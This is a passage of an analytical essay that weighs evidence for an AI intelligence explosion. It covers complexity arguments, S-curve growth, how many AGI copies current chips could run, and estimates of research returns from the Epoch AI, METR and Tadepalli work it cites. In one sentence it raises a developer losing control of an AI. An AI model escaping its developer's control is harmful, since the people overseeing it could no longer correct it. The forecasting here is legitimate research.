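Gwern also argues that complexity theory, the study of how computing time grows with the size of a problem, cannot settle the question because it leaves out constant factors. Two programs may slow down in the same way as problems get larger, yet one may always be a thousand times faster. If difficulty grows with the square of the problem's size, the faster program can solve problems about 32 times as large in the same time. The advantage helps much less if difficulty grows exponentially. If it doubles with every unit of size, for example, the faster program can solve problems only about ten units larger.

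A small advantage can still decide a contest. In 2016 the chess program Komodo was rated 3,358, while Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was 2,882. Gwern calculates that Komodo would win about 94% of games against Carlsen at his peak and, ignoring draws, about 99.8% of five-game matches. Diminishing returns can also add up to a large gain. Humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats, and although each extra neuron probably added less than the last, humans have travelled to the moon.

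Many hard problems also become manageable if an approximate answer will do. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Finding the exact answer can take an enormous amount of computing, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. Engineers can also change the problem, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor so that a robot that sees badly can find its way. Protein folding, one of Naam's own examples of an exponentially difficult problem, became much easier when AlphaFold learned to predict structures without simulating every physical interaction.

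Even the theoretical barriers are less certain than they seem. Gwern notes that some rest on unproved conjectures, such as the widely held belief that P does not equal NP, which means that some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check. Naam also never showed that designing intelligence follows a square rule or any other, so the calculation only describes what would happen if it did.

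### Feedback loops and S-curves

Steve Newman makes a similar argument from the experience of ordinary companies. In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, written when GPT-4 was new, he points out that no manufacturer has taken over the world by reinvesting its profits in research, even though research can make it more efficient and so give it more profit to reinvest. He imagines a firm that spends $10 million a year making widgets and $5 million on research that makes production 3% more efficient. The improvement saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes more than 16 years to pay for itself, and the feedback loop is too weak to drive runaway growth.

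Stronger loops may grow exponentially for a while before they run into a limit. The resulting curve is S-shaped, and its early part looks just like exponential growth. Thorstad gives world population as one example. It grew so fast in the twentieth century that a well-known model from 1960 predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth has slowed instead, and the United Nations expects the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

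This is good evidence against extending a growth curve forever, but almost everyone who predicts a fast take-off already expects growth to level off. The disagreement is about where it will level off. Ord describes a plausible path on which AI first improves at the speed of human research, then accelerates as machines shorten each round of improvement, then grows at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally levels off. This path is roughly S-shaped but includes an intelligence explosion. Growth might stop at the limits of current chips, of neural networks or of the available training data, all of which could be far below the limits of intelligence itself.

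Newman argues more specifically that several obstacles will appear at about human level. AI will have less to learn from human writing, the easy improvements will be gone, and intelligence may become harder to increase as there are more facts and connections to track. He guesses that fully automating AI research might multiply its workforce a hundredfold, but progress might then only double in speed for some years, or continue at its old pace. He leaves open whether AI better than the best human researchers could start a runaway loop.

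That forecast now looks too cautious about timing. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that progress there had roughly doubled in speed by October 2026, mostly because of AI, although AI could not yet do all of the research. Developers have also reduced their dependence on human writing by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. But Newman's proposed test still seems right. If AI keeps improving only because companies spend exponentially more on research, self-improvement is not driving the progress. Anthropic's results do not clearly pass this test, because growth in its experimental compute may account for some of the acceleration.

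### Fast AI, slower effects

People can doubt that AI will take off and still expect it to progress quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and regard AI as a transformative technology. They argue that its effects on society will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations can change. Kapoor and Narayanan took a related position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet.

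Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years because of safety risks and regulation. They ask whether simulations or better regulation could shorten the trials without making medicines less safe. Institutions can widen this kind of bottleneck, so it sets no permanent limit.

It also provides little evidence about whether AI research itself will accelerate. An AI company can test a new training method on its own computers without waiting for patients, and it can use the result before hospitals, schools or governments have adapted to the previous model. Capabilities could therefore advance much faster than their effects on society. If so, slow adoption would delay many of AI's benefits but would not necessarily protect society from an AI that its developer cannot control.

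Kapoor and colleagues have a separate reason to doubt forecasts of runaway AI research. They see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. Deciding which research question is worth months of work is an open-ended task, and nobody can score the decision immediately. If AI remains poor at such decisions, people will stay involved and limit the speed of research, even if AI writes all the code and runs every experiment. They treat this as something to test, and plan to repeat their experiments on open-ended research as models improve.

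## How many copies of an AGI could existing hardware run?

If AI learns to choose research questions as well as people do, the number of researchers will depend mainly on the number of chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, stresses that the relevant compute is inference compute, not training compute. If running one copy of the first AGI takes nearly all the available hardware, its developer gains only one researcher on the first day. The size of today's clusters and current running costs give a rough idea of how likely that is.

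### From training run to workforce

A model can need all of its developer's hardware to train but little of it to run, because training processes an enormous amount of data in a few months. Running a language model takes about two operations per token for each active parameter (an adjustable number the model uses for that token), while training takes about six.

Suppose a developer spends 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days on a model with 200 billion active parameters. The speed of the cluster, and the speed needed for one copy that writes 100 tokens a second, are:

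cluster: 10²⁶ FLOP ÷ 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

one copy: 2 × 200 billion × 100 tokens per second = 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s

The cluster could therefore run about 290,000 such streams if it used its chips as efficiently as it did in training. The number of training tokens leads to the same answer. At six operations per parameter per token, 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to train on about 83 trillion tokens, so the cluster processed almost 10 million tokens per second. A running copy generates only 100 tokens per second, and each takes a third as much computation as a training token.

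A larger training run increases the number of copies that the training cluster could run. If the developer uses ten times as much compute in the same 100 days, and splits the increase evenly between a larger model and more data, the cluster must be ten times as fast. Each copy needs only about three times as much compute, so the cluster could run about three times as many copies.

*Counting AGIs* quotes a very similar estimate for GPT-4: about 300,000 copies, each producing ten words a second. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* treats ten words a second as human thinking speed. 100 tokens a second is about 75 words a second, so by that measure each of the 290,000 copies would think about seven times as fast as a person.

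The number could also be much smaller. Suppose one researcher's work takes 100 streams, because the AI reasons at length, tries many approaches in parallel and checks the results, and that the chips run at a tenth of the utilisation they reached in training. Then the cluster can run only about 290 researchers. Together, these two assumptions reduce the number by a factor of a thousand, so the estimate depends heavily on whether they are realistic.

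### Memory and long contexts

The assumption about utilisation is fairly accurate. A language model first reads the whole request at once, which takes a lot of calculation. It then writes its answer one token at a time, and the chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each token. Much of their calculating power is unused while they wait for memory.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses Kimi K2.6 as an example. This open-weight model (one that anyone can download) has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. The parameters fill 500 gigabytes, so even a rack of 72 of Nvidia's GB200 chips needs almost a millisecond to read them once. After each reading, the rack can write a token for each of hundreds of users. But it must also read each user's *cache*, a stored record of the conversation so far, and users with different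 conversations can't share one. Longer conversations have larger caches, so the rack can serve fewer of them.

Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 real tests of a nearly identical model. The chips reached about 65% of their theoretical calculating speed and 30% of their theoretical memory speed. A rack that was expected to write about 640,000 tokens a second wrote about 400,000. Writing those tokens uses less than 4% of the rack's peak calculating speed, because most of the computation goes into reading the requests. Large training runs typically use about a third of peak, so a reasonable guess for utilisation on short requests is a tenth of that.

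It is too optimistic for long requests. The next table applies Epoch AI's results to the world's 3.4 million Blackwell chips (GB200 and GB300), which made up about 40% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The last column divides the output by 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed Epoch AI thought users would accept.

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second | Streams at 35 tokens per second |
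|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

A researcher who has to keep a large project in mind is closer to the bottom row, where the same chips support only a fortieth as many streams. However, the table's figures assume that every request is new. A real agent keeps returning to the same text, and a developer that keeps the cache doesn't have to process most of it twice. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a test based on long coding sessions in which more than 95% of the text was already in the cache. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on the model marketplace OpenRouter, compared with 1.4 trillion for people, and that most of what agents read is text they have seen before.

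Caching reduces computation but uses memory. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* compares two Nvidia chips on this kind of work and attributes the newer one's higher output to its 50% larger memory. So an estimate based on operations per second, like the one that gave 290,000 streams, can be badly wrong for agents.

Running each copy faster also reduces the number of copies that the same hardware can run. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) replays real coding sessions, with an average of about 27,000 tokens per request, to measure how many agents a system can serve at once at target speeds of 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second per agent. A system serves fewer agents at faster targets because it can't share each reading of the parameters among as many of them. *AI 2027* forecast a million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of a leading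 company's compute. That speed is 500 words a second, more than three times the fastest target in the test, and the forecast relies on specialised chips and much better algorithms to reach it.

### Harder work takes more compute

It is harder to judge how many streams one researcher needs, but 100 looks pessimistic. Anthropic has run an experiment in which its Claude models researched how a weak AI can supervise a stronger one. Each automated researcher cost about $22 per hour, according to a comment on *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*. Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens written by Claude Opus 4.6, and at that price $22 per hour buys at most about 900,000 tokens an hour, or 240 a second. Each automated researcher therefore used no more than two or three of the streams in the example.

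But this research had a clear numerical score, and the AIs doing it could not do everything a human researcher does. Costs rise steeply when a model works near the limit of its ability. Ord compared what some 2025 models cost per hour of human work completed. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, and about $120 an hour on tasks that take two hours. Grok 4 ranged from $0.40 to $13 an hour. o3 was the most expensive. It failed half of the tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and cost $350 an hour on them, which is more than a skilled person would charge.

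The first AGI will almost by definition work near the limit of what AI can do, so it will probably need an amount of compute near the top of the range. The extreme case is still the o3 demonstration of late 2024, which increased compute 10,000-fold. If one researcher's work took 10,000 streams instead of 100, the cluster in the example could run only about three researchers, so the AGI would be close to the hardware limit, at least on the machine that trained it.

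Token prices also vary between models, and in May 2026 GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that the difference is partly profit and partly due to GPT-5.5 being a considerably larger model. A developer running its own AGI would not pay this profit, so public prices overstate how much hardware each copy takes.

### The chips that exist now

A developer could also run copies on hardware outside the cluster that trained the model. At a third of peak speed, the training run in the example needs about 35,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres hold about 1.7 million, almost 50 times as many, based on the power capacity OpenAI disclosed. If OpenAI used all of them to run the model, the pessimistic count would rise from 290 researchers to about 14,000, and the optimistic one from 290,000 streams to about 14 million.

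OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, and other companies own most of the world's chips. At the rate of growth in quarterly sales that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports, total AI chip sales should rise from 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 to more than 50 million by the end of 2026.

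Cannell's 2023 bound on a sudden take-off assumed that the whole world had a million GPUs. One data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, now has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. With 50 million GPUs, an AGI could train itself up four levels in about two and a half days if human level takes 10²⁴ FLOP, or two levels if it takes 10²⁶. The next level would take more than three weeks in either case. With OpenAI's 1.7 million chips alone, it could rise two levels within a week in the 10²⁴ case and one in the 10²⁶ case. Multiplying the number of GPUs by fifty therefore adds less than two levels.

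A stock of chips fifty times larger can run fifty times as many copies. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents the chips made from 2025 to 2027 could run. It starts from expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many AI chips manufacturers can produce, and converts these into a number of Nvidia GB300 chips. It then multiplies that number by how many agents each chip can serve, counting one continuously running session as one agent.

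Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that existing chips could run about 30 to 170 million agents on the most capable models. Claude Fable 5 is at the low end, with 30 to 60 million. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open-weight model. Because agents can run around the clock, each one works about as many hours as four full-time employees. Even 30 million agents would therefore work more hours than the roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

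*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates only 6.8 million AI workers for early 2026. It assumes that each writes 57.6 million tokens in a 160-hour month, or 100 tokens a second. One of its methods divides the AI industry's revenue, about $90 billion a year, by the cost of such a worker. This method counts the workers customers already pay for, while Li and Bye count those that a much larger stock of chips could run if it did nothing else. Because the two estimates measure different quantities, the gap between them overstates the disagreement.

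Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated that OpenAI already had enough hardware for tens of millions of digital workers, but only for a narrow set of tasks. None of these workers is an AGI. Tadepalli explains that such numbers are easy to misread because simple models of research treat a large enough group of weak researchers as equal to a strong one. These models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

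Tadepalli adds that when AI can do more kinds of research work, its developer has to spread the same chips over more tasks. The number of automated researchers therefore increases with better efficiency, which Tadepalli compares to population growth, but not with better capability.

### Why chips are scarce anyway

AI companies keep running short of hardware, even though there is enough to run millions of agents. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them with a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. Anthropic cut customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to use its models at other times. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Fortune reported in November that the company mainly blamed expensive short-term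 computing contracts for its operating loss in that quarter.

Supply has since grown faster than the May estimate. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Capacity to run agents grew faster because newer chips have improved most at what limits agents. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore adds memory and the links between chips to the usual measure of operations per second. NVIDIA says its GB300 racks can serve up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its older H200 chips when each agent must run at the fastest speed in Artificial Analysis' test. That is the manufacturer's best case, but it shows how misleading it can be to count only operations.

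Chips are scarce today because millions of customers want to run models at the same time, each of whom needs only a tiny share of the total. Sandberg's hardware-limited case requires a different kind of scarcity. A developer with the first AGI could move chips from its customers to its own research within days. It would lose revenue, and perhaps the ability to pay for its data centres, so it might move only some of the chips. Even a tenth of OpenAI's chips would run about 1,400 researchers on the pessimistic assumptions.

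Shortages might also turn into a surplus. If 20% of the chips in Li and Bye's estimate served paying customers at current prices, they would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. AI companies' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 even if it kept growing fivefold a year. Li and Bye think demand might not keep up with supply, which would leave a developer with idle hardware at about the time many forecasters expect AI to take over AI research.

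### How fast a copy gets cheaper

An expensive first AGI would not stay expensive for long if recent trends continued. David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Stewart reports that this cost has fallen by about 47% every three months since 2023, or roughly 13-fold a year. The cost of DNA sequencing fell only a quarter as fast.

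The rate of decline depends heavily on the task. An earlier summary by Epoch AI gives a range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year for different levels of performance. The fastest declines are probably a poor guide to AGI, since a small model can learn to do well on a particular test without matching a large one at everything else.

Part of the fall comes from cheaper chips, which would not help a developer with a fixed stock of them. AI chip performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, and somewhat faster for agents, because the chips' capacity to run agents has grown more than their raw calculating power. Excluding this growth leaves a gain of roughly five- to ninefold per year on the same chips. Some of that gain may come from shrinking profit margins, so the real figure could be lower. With a five- to ninefold yearly gain, a developer would need about 13 to 17 months to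 run ten times as many copies of the same AGI without adding chips.

The lag between closed and open-weight models also indicates how quickly a capability spreads. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* for June 2026 finds that open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January, slightly more than in October 2025. But most people could not run the strongest open-weight models at home. Kimi K2.6's parameters take up 500 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of about 20 gaming cards like the one in Byrnes's example.

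Models that do fit on one such card take longer to catch up. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that they match the performance of the best models within about a year. If that also held for AGI, Byrnes's prediction of human-level AI on a gaming PC could come true soon after the first AGI, even if the first one needed a data centre. It may not hold, because small models are often trained on the answers of large ones and do best on the sort of short questions used in benchmarks. Research that takes weeks and requires a large working memory is harder to do on a card with 24 gigabytes.

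### The likely ratio

The evidence suggests that a leading developer will be able to run thousands of copies of the first AGI, and perhaps millions. Under the pessimistic assumptions, OpenAI's chips could run about 14,000 copies. Li and Bye's estimate gives a similar figure. A developer with a tenth of the chips made from 2025 to 2027 could run 3 to 6 million sessions of Claude Fable 5, equivalent to 30,000 to 60,000 researchers if 100 sessions count as one researcher.

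The number falls below a thousand only under further unfavorable assumptions. If the first AGI takes ten times as much training compute as the example, each copy will need about three times as much compute to run, which leaves about 4,500 copies. If the developer can also spare only a fifth of its chips, 900 remain. A large AI laboratory might employ about that many researchers, but the copies would work around the clock.

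The ratio could be close to one only if a single AGI needed more than a million streams at the reduced utilisation. A developer might accept that for a demonstration, or if adding reasoning time were the only way it had found to reach human level, but is unlikely to do so for everyday research. Long before a company paid for a million streams to replace one person, it would have found cheaper systems useful for parts of the job, and many copies of those systems would already be running.

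Even then the shortage would be brief. If efficiency rose five- to ninefold a year, a fixed stock of chips that could run one copy at first could run a thousand in about three to four years. If the developer's capacity to run agents also grew 4.6-fold a year, reaching a thousand copies would take a little over two years. Both estimates assume that efficiency improves no faster than it did before AGI.

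## Do gains in AI software outpace the effort they cost?

Thousands of AGI copies could put far more work into software than human researchers do. Progress would keep accelerating only if *r* is above one, meaning that efficiency more than doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Estimates of *r* come from years when people did nearly all the research and the stock of chips was growing, because nobody has yet seen AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips.

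When efficiency improves at a steady percentage rate, growth in research effort exactly makes up for the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Cunningham and colleagues show that *r* is then the ratio of two growth rates:

*r* = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

The rates are easiest to compare in doublings. Suppose efficiency triples in a year while research effort grows 2.4-fold. Efficiency then doubles about 1.58 times and effort about 1.26 times, so *r*, the ratio of the two, is about 1.25. If effort also tripled, *r* would be exactly one.

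### How fast efficiency improves

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated the first of these rates in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They studied pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Across 231 models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, so efficiency rose almost threefold a year. Their margin of error runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a yearly gain of between 1.8-fold and 6.3-fold.

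That estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it covers only the period before developers began training models to reason at length. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), by Ho and others, puts results from many tests on a single scale of capability and separates the effect of better software from that of more compute. It estimates that software gains are about sixfold a year. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho (2026) estimates about tenfold a year for the whole development process. The later figures include improvements outside pretraining, so the rise from threefold to tenfold does not necessarily mean that progress sped up.

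Anthropic's account of its own models supports the higher figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan adds that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Ord estimates that xAI had used about that much a year earlier for the later stages of Grok 4's training alone.

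Public estimates of the compute used for Claude models have typically been too high, according to Kaplan. If outsiders overestimated recent models by more than older ones, they have also underestimated how fast efficiency is improving. But the largest models may be exceptions, because "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's strongest models used more than 10²⁶, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

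Anthropic's fast algorithmic progress could have come from spending much more on researchers and experiments, so it does not by itself imply a high *r*. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### When growth is not steady

The formula for *r* works only while efficiency grows at a steady rate, and its growth may no longer be steady. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, which measures how badly each model predicts text it was not trained on. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) shows that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 until then.

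This makes an old growth rate a poor guide to the present one. It does not mean that efficiency is improving seven times as fast, because loss also depends on how much compute and data went into each model, and OpenAI measured loss only on text from its own code.

Using newer growth rates creates other problems. After a sudden rise in research effort, efficiency takes time to reach its new rate of growth, so the formula gives too low an *r*. It gives too high an *r* if researchers count only human staff while AIs do more and more of the work. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report from OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run AI for coding grew 100-fold in six months, an increase that a count of employees would not include.

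### Whose effort counts?

It is unclear how fast research effort grew, even in the years before AI did much of the research. Tadepalli reports that the number of employees at leading AI companies has grown by a factor of 2.3 to 2.4 a year since late 2022. Across the whole sector, research and engineering staff grew by only about 23% a year. If effort includes compute for experiments, total effort at the leading companies grew by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

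The value of *r* depends heavily on how research effort is measured. If efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year, *r* would be about 1.1 based on the companies' own staff, 0.8 based on those staff plus experimental compute, and 4.4 based on staff across the whole sector. The last figure makes sense only if leading companies get most of their improvements from research that others share, while the lower ones make more sense if these companies depend on their own, increasingly secret, work. Headcounts are also a crude measure because they include sales staff and give a new graduate the same weight as an experienced researcher.

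### Published estimates of r

Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated *r* for computer chess in *Estimating idea production* (2024), and Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated it for computer vision and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The table compares their results, as Tadepalli reports them, with Forethought's.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of *r* | Range |
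|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above one, but this supports runaway progress less strongly than it seems to. Two of the estimates come from computer vision, so they are not independent evidence. Davidson and Houlden adjusted theirs largely by judgement, and Eth and Davidson's range falls to between 0.5 and 2 when the stock of chips is fixed.

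The estimate for language models is the most relevant and the most favourable, since even the bottom of its range is slightly above one, but it depends on the same uncertain figures for efficiency and staff. The chess estimate is the least favourable, though chess programs are a narrow kind of software and may have run out of easy improvements sooner than language models will.

### Taking over tasks and doing them cheaply

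A single value of *r* combines all software progress into one quantity. Tadepalli divides it into *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency*, how much of that work a given amount of compute can do. In this model, progress on fixed hardware keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough.

Even if AI becomes so efficient that its labour is practically free, the tasks that only people can do will hold back the rest, as in Thorstad's argument about slow steps. How much this limits progress depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. Below one, the scarcer input eventually sets the limit:

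largest possible gain in research output = (1 ÷ share of tasks left to people)^(1 ÷ (1 − elasticity))

If the elasticity is zero, meaning that extra work on one task can't make up for too little on another, automating half the tasks can at most double research output. With Tadepalli's middle value of 0.61, the limit is almost sixfold, and at the same elasticity it rises to about 370-fold when people do only a tenth of the tasks. Research can therefore keep accelerating without full automation, as long as the share of tasks done by people keeps shrinking fast enough.

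Progress also slows if AI learns to do more tasks but becomes no cheaper to run, because the supply of AI labour stays the same while improvements become harder to find.

Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each kind of progress. *Efficiency returns* are *r* as before, but mainly for the compute needed to run a model rather than train it. *Capability returns* are how many times the limit set by human labour doubles each time research effort doubles. Both returns have to be above one.

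#### Efficiency returns: 1.07

Half of the efficiency estimate comes from *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues. The study tracked how quickly the price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell for open-weight models. After removing the part of the decline that came from cheaper hardware, it found an efficiency gain of about 3.2-fold a year.

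Tadepalli divides the other half of the weight equally among three older estimates. The first is the almost threefold yearly gain in pretraining. The second, from image recognition, is about 2.5-fold a year. The third is 9% a year, because it counts only language-model improvements that help equally in small and large training runs. The weighted average is a 2.5-fold gain a year. Staff at leading companies grew 2.4-fold a year, which gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

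A fall of about 6% would bring that figure down to one. The figure would be about 1.2 without the 9% estimate and about 1.4 if it came only from the price study. But that study's prices came from a small set of models over about a year and a half, so it is not clearly more reliable than the average.

#### Capability returns: 3.45

Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. From the time people needed for METR's test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. These estimates lead to capability returns of 3.45.

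This looks comfortably above one, but the conversion depends on very little data. The 60% figure comes from 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while research projects can last for months. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, so an AI that does well on them may still be unable to do real research of the same length.

Capability returns fall to about 1.4 if the calculation includes all tasks longer than one hour, and to about the same level if the elasticity is zero. Together, the two changes reduce them below one, to about 0.5.

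#### Why 49% is not a probability

To allow for these uncertainties, Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with different values for six inputs. Both returns were above one in 49% of the runs. Only the capability returns were above one in 37%, only the efficiency returns were in 7%, and neither was in the remaining 7%.

The result depends mainly on how fast efficiency improves. Progress kept accelerating in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

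Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the chance of a software intelligence explosion. The figure is the share of draws from ranges meant to cover the published evidence, and someone else could reasonably choose other ranges. The data are noisy, describe past AI development, and come from different periods. The staff figures start in late 2022, while the price figures cover only April 2024 to November 2025.

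The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so a shortage of chips might prevent some of the explosions it predicts. On the other hand, it treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only a cheaper way to do an existing task. Forecasters who expect a fast take-off often think such an AI would matter much more.

### How much does a better model add to research?

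Cunningham and colleagues approach the question through the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. For progress to accelerate on fixed hardware, the product of three numbers must be greater than one:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained from efficiency > 1

The first number, *r*, is set at one because efficiency and research effort had both grown about threefold a year. The third, inferred from how the index rises with training compute, is about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

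If *r* is one, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, so each point must add about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so under these assumptions, Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made software engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up. That is about 9% per point, compounded, which makes the product of the three numbers only about 0.56.

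The 9% is generous, since it relies on self-reports and treats faster engineering as faster research. If engineers were only 1.6 times as fast, as *My picture of the present in AI* estimates, each of the same 16 points would have added about 3%.

### Changing the return to research

A different value for the first of the three numbers could reverse this result. The table shows how the required gain per index point changes with *r*. In the rows for sixfold and tenfold efficiency growth, research effort still grows threefold a year.

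| Basis for *r* | *r* | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency grows threefold a year | 1.0 | 15% |
| Efficiency grows sixfold a year | 1.6 | 9.4% |
| Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models | 1.9 | 8.1% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 2.1 | 7.3% |

Before rounding, the fourfold speed-up works out at 8.7% per point, which falls just short in the second row but is enough in the last two. So someone who accepts both Ho's tenfold estimate and the engineers' reports could conclude that progress is already accelerating by itself. But the tenfold estimate is recent, and research effort has probably also grown faster recently. If so, *r* is lower than the last row suggests.

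The 9% is also an average over more than a year, so the latest models may add much more per point than earlier ones did. If all of the fourfold speed-up had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 17%, above even the strictest threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

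METR later found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which fits this view, though growth in experimental compute may explain part of the speedup.

### A check from research budgets

Company spending provides another way to estimate the same number. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one more index point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the AI. How much those copies add to overall research depends on how important AI labour is compared with human researchers and experiments. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI researchers is a rough measure of that importance.

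If *r* is one, a company would need to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold. At the low end of the estimate, even its entire budget would barely be enough. This suggests the feedback is still too weak at companies that spend most of their research money on people and experiments, but should strengthen as AI does more of the research.

Companies had not published the necessary figures when Cunningham and colleagues wrote. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* begins to fill that gap by including figures on how the company divides its compute.

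### More copies as well as better ones

In their main calculation, Cunningham and colleagues count only the research gains from more capable AI. They leave out the gain from running more copies on the same chips, the kind of progress that Tadepalli finds most likely to limit an explosion. Adding it would raise their total, and could push it above one even if the gain from more capable AI alone would not.

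They think this extra effect is weak for now. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human researchers kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Running more copies of an AI that has stopped finding improvements adds little, although a more capable model might get much further before it stalls.

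Both calculations also use past gains to predict what AI could do on fixed hardware. That is optimistic if some gains appear only in ever larger training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, however, Davidson (2026) expects this to weaken the case only slightly.

### Is it progress in algorithms or in data?

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency usually include every improvement that more compute does not explain. Better training data is one of them, and Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that it accounts for most of the total. This could lower *r* in two ways. Developers may be spending fast-growing sums on data, and the estimates of research effort leave this spending out. Some of the gains may have come from collecting more human writing, and an AI cannot repeat those gains indefinitely by thinking harder.

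Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the idea with small language models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models on different combinations of the two and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient.

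The two kinds of gain were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. If research effort grew 2.4-fold a year, as staff numbers did at leading companies, *r* would be about 0.7. Without the gains from data, *r* would be only about 0.25.

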